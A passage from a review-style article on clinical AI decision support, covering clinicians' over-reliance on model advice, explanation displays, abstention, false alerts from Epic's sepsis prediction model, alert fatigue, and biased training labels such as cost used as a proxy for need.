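The trial's design also limits what a hospital can take from the result. Physicians saw both parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear which one worked. The researchers planted the errors, whereas in practice the three rating models would have to detect a language model's own mistakes, which they might share. Sessions lasted about 75 minutes, or about 12 minutes per case, which leaves more time to look into a red light than many clinicians have.

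### Explanations

Explanations are meant to make an AI's output easier to check. If clinicians defer because checking takes effort, as suggested in the previous section, a good explanation should reduce over-reliance without making them more suspicious of correct outputs.

The skin-image study by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared four displays. Each participant judged 12 images using one display. The first display gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images.

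The 623 lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

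The written explanation has the best result in the last column because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. If the effects stayed the same size, the explanation would no longer beat the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. A developer who chose a display by average accuracy would therefore pick the one that made the AI's errors most persuasive.

GPT-4V wrote each explanation to fit a prediction that another model had already made, so wrong predictions also came with supporting explanations. In one case, the AI classified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay reader cannot easily tell that it means little here. Lay participants also found written explanations convincing when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

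The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from an image with no list of options. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two gains could be chance (p = 0.27).

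Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy under any display. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, arguing that physicians test an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form their initial opinion. But the result could also reflect the physicians' low accuracy. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose, and a physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did in the same task, so expertise probably gives some protection, but the physicians' over-reliance rate can't be determined from their accuracy alone.

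However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanations (r = 0.49) than without AI (r = 0.08), which could help them recognise when they need a colleague's opinion.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) counted how often clinicians followed wrong advice. They randomised 101 US radiologists to work without help or with GPT-4 advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no help. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

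| Format | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 9.9% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 12.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 9.2% | 30.4% |

These rates cover outputs in which the diagnosis and the explanation were both right or both wrong. For the list, they refer to the first diagnosis. The list did worse on both counts, even though doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses outside it.

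They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to spot a model's errors. In the table, radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses more often with the reasoning than with the list, but no more often than with a plain diagnosis. Part of the step-by-step group's higher accuracy came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The group still did better than the plain group after adjustment for this, but the difference was no longer significant in an analysis restricted to cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The rates for wrong advice are also based on few cases, because GPT-4 made only four errors in the step-by-step format. The reasoning also takes longer to read, at about 190 words per case compared with about 60 for the plain diagnosis.

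Citations, a different kind of explanation, can both reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the system's right one in 77% of cases when at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34% when none did. The same apparent support also made them abandon right answers when the system was wrong. They had good reason to use it as a guide, because the system was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters judged that a source supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the other questions. A hospital that removed the citations to prevent the harmful reversals would probably lose many of the helpful corrections too.

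### Accuracy on similar past cases

Suppliers and hospitals often tell users how accurate a model is overall. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants who worked with the AI. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. They made better decisions when they were told how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, and this information was especially useful when the AI was confident but wrong.

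The participants do not appear to have been clinicians. The results seem to come from the experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025). People in that experiment made 40 decisions about individuals described in tables, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and earned a bonus for good results. The questionnaire asked whether the average person could outperform the AI, which makes sense only for a task that needs no medical training. Gurney and colleagues rely on argument to apply the findings to physicians.

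The argument is reasonable, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every patient and so cannot help a clinician decide which outputs to reject. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases of a common type, which make up three quarters of the total, and in 50% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A clinician who is right 70% of the time on both types, and who knows only the overall figure, does best by always following the model and is also right 80% of the time. A clinician who knows the model's accuracy on each type can follow it on the common type and decide the other cases alone, which makes them right 85% of the time.

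This gain comes from clinicians rejecting advice on the types of patient where the model is weak, so it doesn't reduce their use of correct advice on common cases. They also reject some correct advice on the weak types, which is worthwhile only if they are more accurate than the model there. Many hospitals have no estimate of their clinicians' unaided accuracy on each type of patient.

The signal also requires past cases with known outcomes and a sound rule for deciding which of them are similar to the current patient. Both are hardest to obtain for unusual patients, for whom clinicians most need the warning. If the model was right in 16 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, but a display that showed only "80%" would hide that uncertainty.

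If overall accuracy figures don't affect clinicians either, the light probably caused most of the effect in the traffic-light nudge trial. But the light shows other models' ratings of a single recommendation, which is a different kind of evidence from a record of past results.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to trust a system more by using it with good feedback than by having it explained to them, because their participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better. But feedback alone is not enough, since the doctors in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues saw 60 outcomes and still believed in a worthless label. Training based on feedback would probably have to show people the model's results sorted by type of patient, including types on which it often fails.

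### Recording a judgement first

To reduce anchoring, Xu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's output until the clinician has recorded a view. Their experiment randomised whether participants saw the output before or after giving their own answer. A larger share of participants were right only on images that the AI also got right when the AI came first. Among lay people the difference averaged 8.4 points and was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians given written explanations it was 19 points, but that is about four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups. Final accuracy was practically the same in both orders.

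Recording an answer before seeing the system's advice only partly prevents over-reliance. The physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues always did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the system contradicted. They also adopted the system's right answer in 64% of the cases where their own was wrong. Dermatologists in another experiment, described in the first section, also answered first but did so in only 10%. Committing to an answer may make some clinicians reluctant to change it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped physicians much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

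In the trial by Everett and colleagues with a customised GPT-4, physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case on average and those who saw the AI's answer first took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the answer-first group had not followed the procedure in every case. Excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds, so making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer added about a minute and a half per case. After the answer-first physicians read the AI's answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

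A model that is given the physician's answer also provides a less independent second opinion. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Instructing the model to disregard the physician's answer did not fully solve the problem. It would be safer for the software to get the model's answer before giving the model anything the physician has written.

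Xu and colleagues also propose requesting a second human opinion whenever the AI's advice substantially changes the first answer. As a rough estimate based on the results from Chanda and colleagues, this rule would have sent at least 133 of their physicians' 736 decisions (18%) to a colleague to catch 23 harmful changes. That workload may be acceptable for a suspected cancer but hardly for every rash. The rule would also miss any wrong answer that the AI had confirmed.

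### Letting the model abstain

A model can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. The clinician then has no wrong suggestion to anchor on. The developer chooses how much to withhold, balancing coverage (the share of cases in which the model answers) against the error rate of the remaining answers.

In the invented example from the first section, the model was right in 900 of 1,000 decisions, and clinicians rejected 10% of right outputs and followed 60% of wrong ones. Suppose the model now abstains in 100 cases, of which it would have got 50 right and 50 wrong. If clinicians had seen its output, they would have decided 65 of these cases correctly (45 by following right outputs and 20 by rejecting wrong ones). Abstention therefore helps only if clinicians working alone get more than 65 right, and cases that are hard for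 the model may also be hard for people.

The usual rates would not show the benefit or the drawback of abstention. Clinicians in the example now follow 30 wrong outputs instead of 60, but their over-reliance rate is still 60% because the number of wrong outputs has also halved. The 50 correct outputs that the model withheld do not count as under-reliance, since clinicians had no chance to reject them. To judge abstention, a hospital has to compare final decisions across all patients, including those for whom the model gave no answer.

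*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested abstention with clinicians who decided how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of three causes, and the AI made a separate prediction for each. In the abstention condition, the display withheld potentially harmful predictions and showed the clinician that the AI had abstained. This reduced the overall harm from wrong advice, but clinicians missed more conditions that needed treatment. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An untreated cause of respiratory failure can be fatal, so a hospital could reasonably prefer to show every prediction, even if that leads to more errors overall.

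The experiment also assumed a mechanism that could identify the harmful predictions. Language models, at least, have not been good at this. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave several of them psychiatric cases, some of which experts had judged to contain too little information for a diagnosis, and told the models they could abstain. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the insufficient cases, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. Both are small models from 2025, and larger ones may do better. Across the models tested, though, those that diagnosed fewer of the insufficient cases tended to decline more of the answerable ones.

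A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will abstain when it should. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites work by Machcha and colleagues in which models with high diagnostic performance did not necessarily do so. It also criticises earlier tests for treating all abstentions alike, regardless of what should happen next. If a blood result is missing, the useful response is to request it, but if the patient is unlike those the model learned from, a specialist should take the case. Displaying the reason for an abstention might also make clinicians less likely to mistake it for a sign that nothing is wrong. A trial could test this by counting missed treatments with and without the reason displayed.

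## How frequent false alerts lead clinicians to ignore correct ones

The experiments on display and training mostly tested whether clinicians follow a model when it is wrong. But when a model raises many false alerts, clinicians may stop responding to alerts, including correct ones. False alerts are well documented in sepsis prediction because hundreds of hospitals run the same commercial model and several have published how often it is wrong.

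Researchers usually identify sepsis cases by applying a rule to the medical record. Most recent studies use Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's model at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. They counted a patient as septic once staff had ordered antibiotics and a body fluid culture, and the patient's score on a short organ failure scale had risen by at least two points.

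### The arithmetic of 1,000 admissions

At Tufts, 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. With a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. In 1,000 admissions, those rates give the following counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

About 14.5% of the alerts are correct, so clinicians see six false alerts for every true one. The general formula is:

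PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The false alerts outnumber the true ones because there are 29 patients without sepsis for every patient with it. Even a false alarm rate of 12.4% produces many false alerts when it applies to 967 people. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 98%. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, borrows the term "accuracy paradox" for this effect. A tool with acceptable technical performance seems poor to its users because many of its alerts are false when the condition is rare.

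PPV can be lower in a group with higher prevalence if specificity is also lower in that group. Sepsis was ten times as common in Tufts patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet the PPV was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%). Almost a third of the older patients without sepsis triggered an alert, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. On these figures, patients over 69 accounted for about a quarter of hospital stays and three fifths of the false alerts. Nurses on a ward for older people would therefore see a much higher rate of false alerts than the hospital's average suggests.

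### Version 1 of Epic's model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published much about its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients (6,971) but missed 67% of those with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

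Many of the correct alerts also added little. The study's abstract reports that only 183 flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics in time. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, clinicians who rechecked a patient every time the score exceeded 6 would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

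Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes.

The number of alerts also depends on which patients are in the hospital. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts across the 24 hospitals rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

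The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even correct alerts take up nurses' time, and the alerts increased just as staff were caring for many severely ill patients.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated tuned versions in 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems. For comparison, they set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. In the table below, the row for flagged encounters is estimated from the published rates.

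| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Flagged encounters per 1,000 | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

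Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14 in the same health systems. Even so, at least 74% of the patients version 2 flagged did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Alerts were most frequent just after admission and then gradually declined. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model did worse at two health systems partly because they contributed only large referral hospitals, whose patients are more complex and more often develop sepsis during their stay. The model seems better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

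Staff at all four systems could see the alerts, which might have inflated the accuracy figures. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so some alerts could have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 went live, which suggests the effect was small.

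Results from Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, also support the figures, because its clinicians could not see the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a locally trained version 2 had a PPV of 0.20 at 60% sensitivity across 198,494 encounters there, within the range of the other four systems. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11.4% of those flagged had sepsis. No threshold gave a PPV above 0.50.

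The overall AUROC at Mass General Brigham was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, so most were easy to rank below the septic ones, which raised the overall AUROC. A hospital that plans to show alerts mainly on its wards should therefore expect an AUROC below 0.89.

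Whether an alert is false also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions. The definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting gave the highest AUROC (0.94), but the PPV at its best-balanced threshold was only 6.8% because just 1.2% of encounters met that definition.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues obtained two very different AUROCs from the same hospital stays because they analyzed the scores in two ways. Their patient-level analysis used one score per stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Their prediction-level analysis used a score for every hour, which was the highest from the previous two hours.

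| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The gap arises partly because the patient-level analysis leaves out some alerts. If a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday, Monday's alert falls outside the eight-hour window. The patient-level analysis excludes it, but the prediction-level analysis counts it as false. A patient without sepsis whose score stays high all day adds one false alert to the patient-level count and up to 24 to the prediction-level count.

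Length of stay also makes the model look more accurate than it is. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 6.8 days, but those without it stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level AUROC does not correspond to any real clinical decision, because it combines an eight-hour window for one group with the entire stay for the other.

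The prediction-level figures also have problems, because an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false even though a doctor might find it useful. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted sepsis at any later point in the hospital stay, they found one case for every four to eight alerts, compared with one for every 24 to 69 with a four-hour limit. They suggest that this longer horizon suits decisions such as adding a patient to a watchlist. Shorter horizons are more informative for alerts meant to prompt a nurse to act immediately.

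Tufts used the standard version of the model, not one tuned to its own patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expect tuning to improve the results. Tuned versions had higher prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems with a 12-hour limit, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with an eight-hour limit. But tuning may not reduce false alerts much. The four systems had 21 to 35 alerts per case with the 12-hour limit, and Tufts had about 25 with an eight-hour limit. The time limits and thresholds differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

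### Muting repeat alerts

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert to prevent repeat alerts. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

If a system mutes new alerts for a period after each one, an early false alert can suppress a later correct one. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 1:00 and sepsis begins at 9:30. The 1:00 alert counts as false because sepsis did not follow within eight hours. A new alert from 2:00 onwards would have been correct, but the system stays muted until 9:00, half an hour before onset. Patients who develop sepsis often have such early alerts, so muting tends to suppress alerts for the patients who most need them.

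The simulation is harsher than practice in one respect, because it muted every alert automatically, whereas many hospitals let clinicians decide. A nurse who examined the patient at 1:00 and was worried could leave the alert active or watch the patient more closely. But if clinicians mute alerts by reflex, practice is close to the simulation.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also simulated muting alerts for eight hours. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. They recommend combining muting with a way to sort true alerts from false ones, such as a quick check by a bedside nurse or a short team meeting.

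### What false alerts do to clinicians

None of these validations of Epic's model measured how clinicians responded to the alerts. Evidence that false alerts reduce the value of correct ones comes mainly from studies of other tools.

*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,047 colonoscopies performed by eight endoscopists in Seoul. The endoscopists performed some without AI and others with one of two systems that draw a box around possible polyps. Both systems found all 80 polyps in a set of test videos, but one produced more than twice as many false marks as the other.

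| | No AI | Noisier system | Quieter system |
|---|---|---|---|
| False marks per minute of test video | – | 3.28 | 1.24 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients whose removed growths were all insignificant | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

The last row covers only patients who had something removed. Doctors found adenomas in more patients with the quieter system. They did not with the noisier system, even though it detected polyps equally well in the test videos. The noisier system also led to more unnecessary removals. So the doctors seem to have ignored some correct marks and acted on some false ones, although the study did not record their response to each mark.

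Needless removals increased mainly among doctors who already had high detection rates. Chung and colleagues speculate that these doctors are more vigilant and so more inclined to act on any mark.

The study was not randomised, and the doctors knew which rooms had AI. The systems also differed in how long their false marks lasted. In 50 minutes of test video, the noisier system produced 117 false marks that lasted between 0.1 and 1 second, compared with 11 from the quieter one. Marks of this length are long enough to catch the eye, so the duration of false marks may matter as well as their number.

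There are two main explanations for why clinicians respond less when alerts are frequent. The overload explanation is that they have too little time and attention to pick out the relevant alerts. The desensitisation explanation is that they get used to an alert and respond to it less over the months. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. These clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders on matters such as vaccines and diabetes tests.

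The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% with a rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, which patients who came late in the season had probably already had elsewhere.

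Six reminders is a small number, and Ancker and colleagues mention a study that did find desensitisation, in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues also could not tell which reminders should have been accepted, and a doctor who ignores the fourth reminder about a test the patient has already refused is behaving sensibly.

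Ancker and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may be probability matching, which means responding to a signal about as often as it proves right. If nurses did this with the sepsis model at Tufts, they would respond to about 14.5% of alerts. Unless they could tell the true alerts from the false ones, they would respond to only about three of the 20 correct alerts in 1,000 admissions. This is a poor strategy if checking a patient takes a few minutes and a missed case can be fatal.

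Alerts with a low positive predictive value (PPV) can still be useful. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where about 0.3% of visits involved sepsis. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported, yet children with sepsis received their first fluids 17 minutes sooner on average after it was introduced. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, but this could be due to chance.

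In those two departments, an alert to the nurse led to a brief team meeting about the child, which may have limited the harm from false alerts. But the evaluation compared earlier patients with later ones, and other aspects of care may have changed. Dutta and colleagues point out another problem with before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts. When staff look harder for sepsis, they record more mild cases, so the death rate among recorded cases falls even if nobody's treatment improves.

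### Measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers often mention alert fatigue but seldom measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Only one review stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. The most common measures across the 22 reviews were the number of alerts (12 reviews), the override rate (10) and the acceptance rate (10). Only three reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

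Alert counts measure the burden on clinicians but not how they respond. The override rate shows how often they dismiss alerts, without separating good decisions from bad ones. At Tufts, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would still override about 85% of them.

Ray and colleagues use a study of drug alerts to illustrate the risk of misjudging why clinicians override them. Clinicians wrongly overrode warnings about drug interactions more often than other types of alert, but these warnings did not have the highest override rate overall. If alert fatigue were the cause, Ray and colleagues would expect similar override rates for every type. The clinicians may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were. In that case, stating the danger more clearly would help more than reducing the number of interaction warnings, which might remove some that patients needed.

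Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained drop in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences such as seasonal workload. They say the measure is hypothetical and needs testing.

The share of alerts that staff respond to appropriately can be a misleading measure when most alerts are false. Suppose a new sepsis model produces 20 correct alerts and 120 false ones. Staff act on 18 of the correct alerts and dismiss 90 of the false ones after a check, so they respond appropriately to 108 of 140 alerts (77%). A year later, the mix of alerts is the same, but staff dismiss them all without looking. If reviewers count each dismissal of a false alert as appropriate, the rate rises to 120 of 140 (86%), even though staff now ignore every correct alert. A hospital can avoid this problem by tracking responses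 to correct alerts separately, which shows how under-reliance changes over time.

If overload reduces responses to alerts from the day a system goes live, as the results from Ancker and colleagues suggest it could, there may be no later fall to detect. Clinicians may also already be tired of other alerts when a new model arrives, which would lower the baseline. Comparing wards or periods with different numbers of alerts could reveal an effect that a trend over time would miss.

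Staff who still trust and notice alerts can also miss correct ones because they have no time to act on them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models services that can help only a limited number of people. If the sepsis model flags 140 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and the team can assess only 70 of them, in no particular order, the team will reach about 10 of the 20. If a higher threshold flagged only 70 patients, 15 of them with sepsis, the team would reach all 15, even though the model would not flag the other 5.

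Chan and colleagues ran simulations based on data from eight New York hospitals with a sepsis warning system. With commonly used alert thresholds, staff attended to up to 40% fewer true cases than with the best threshold. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 could also outperform one with 0.826, by up to 22.8%. These results depend on assumptions about how staff respond, but they suggest that a hospital could compare responses across shifts before blaming alert fatigue. If staff respond to a much larger share of correct alerts on well-staffed shifts, lack of capacity is a more likely cause of the missed alerts.

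### Alert fatigue and over-reliance in the same hospital

Clinicians who ignore a model's alerts can still rely on it too much, because they may take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

*Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes two scenes that its readers would recognise. A ward nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts dismisses the third alert of the night by reflex. A novice notices that a patient is getting slightly worse but delays telling anyone because the system has not flagged anything. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls the novice's mistake "AI Omission Trust", which means treating a missing alert or a low score as active reassurance. Neither source measures how common this mistake is.

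The Tufts figures show how the same clinician could learn both to ignore alerts and to trust their absence. An alert is correct about 14.5% of the time, and 98.5% of patients without an alert do not have sepsis. The second figure is much less informative than it seems, because 96.7% of all patients do not have sepsis. In 1,000 admissions, 13 of the 33 patients with sepsis would have no alert.

Overall rates of under-reliance and over-reliance could hide this problem. Suppose the staff of a ward dismiss every alert and assume that patients without an alert don't have sepsis. They reject 20 of the model's 867 correct outputs, so under-reliance is 2.3%. They follow 13 of its 133 wrong outputs, so over-reliance is 9.8%. The team is right about 967 of 1,000 patients, compared with 867 for the model alone, but it misses all 33 cases of sepsis. A hospital would see the failure only if it calculated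 both rates separately for patients with and without alerts. Under-reliance would then be 100% for patients with alerts, because staff ignore every correct alert, and over-reliance would be 100% for patients without alerts, because staff accept the model's output in every case it misses.

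## How skewed training data produce errors that clinicians pass on

The formula for team accuracy uses one figure for how often the model is right, which can hide errors that are concentrated in particular kinds of patient. Four faults in the training data can cause such errors. Some patients may be missing. The label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, may represent the wrong thing, or it may depend on the treatment that patients received. The inputs may also reveal what the clinician already suspected.

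### Patients missing from the data

A model can learn only from patients with a recorded outcome. Joshi and colleagues give the example of structural heart disease, which doctors diagnose with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is 20 times cheaper and ten times more common. Human experts can't identify the disease from an ECG alone, but there is early evidence that AI models can. Such a model can learn only from people who had both tests, so nearly all its training data come from patients whose doctors saw a reason to order an echocardiogram.

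A hospital could run the model only on patients who are due for an echocardiogram. That might save some unnecessary scans, but it would not help people whose disease nobody suspects. Running it on everyone with an ECG would reach them, but the disease is probably much rarer in that larger group, which would lower the PPV. Developers can partly adjust for this by giving more weight to training patients who resemble the missing ones, if the data contain any.

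A group can also be present in the data but have too few cases to test the model. Dutta and colleagues reported results by patient group for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham. The AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients, so the model did not rank Black patients less accurately. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, however, only one patient had sepsis. With a single case, the AUROC for this group was 0.80 under one definition of sepsis and 0.04 under another. The confidence interval around the 0.80 is narrow, from 0.78 to 0.81, but it gives almost no indication of how the model would rank the next obstetric patient with sepsis.

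Two patient groups can have similar AUROCs and still receive different care. If a model scored everyone in one group ten points too low, that group's AUROC would not change, but fewer of its sick patients would cross the decision threshold.

A model can perform poorly for groups defined by their health or hospital, as well as by demographics. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. More training data might not solve this, because sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

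Evidence can also be missing for whole regions. Sánchez found no eligible study of AI-assisted diagnosis from Latin America, where health systems usually import these tools without evaluating them locally.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known case of a wrong label comes from US programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score in 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

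The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the next year, and it did not use race. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Patients who needed care but did not get it cost little, so the algorithm gave them low scores.

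The score was fair as a prediction of cost but not as a measure of need. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that threshold. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill, that share rose to 46.5%.

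The researchers also trained three new models in the same way but with different labels, and looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
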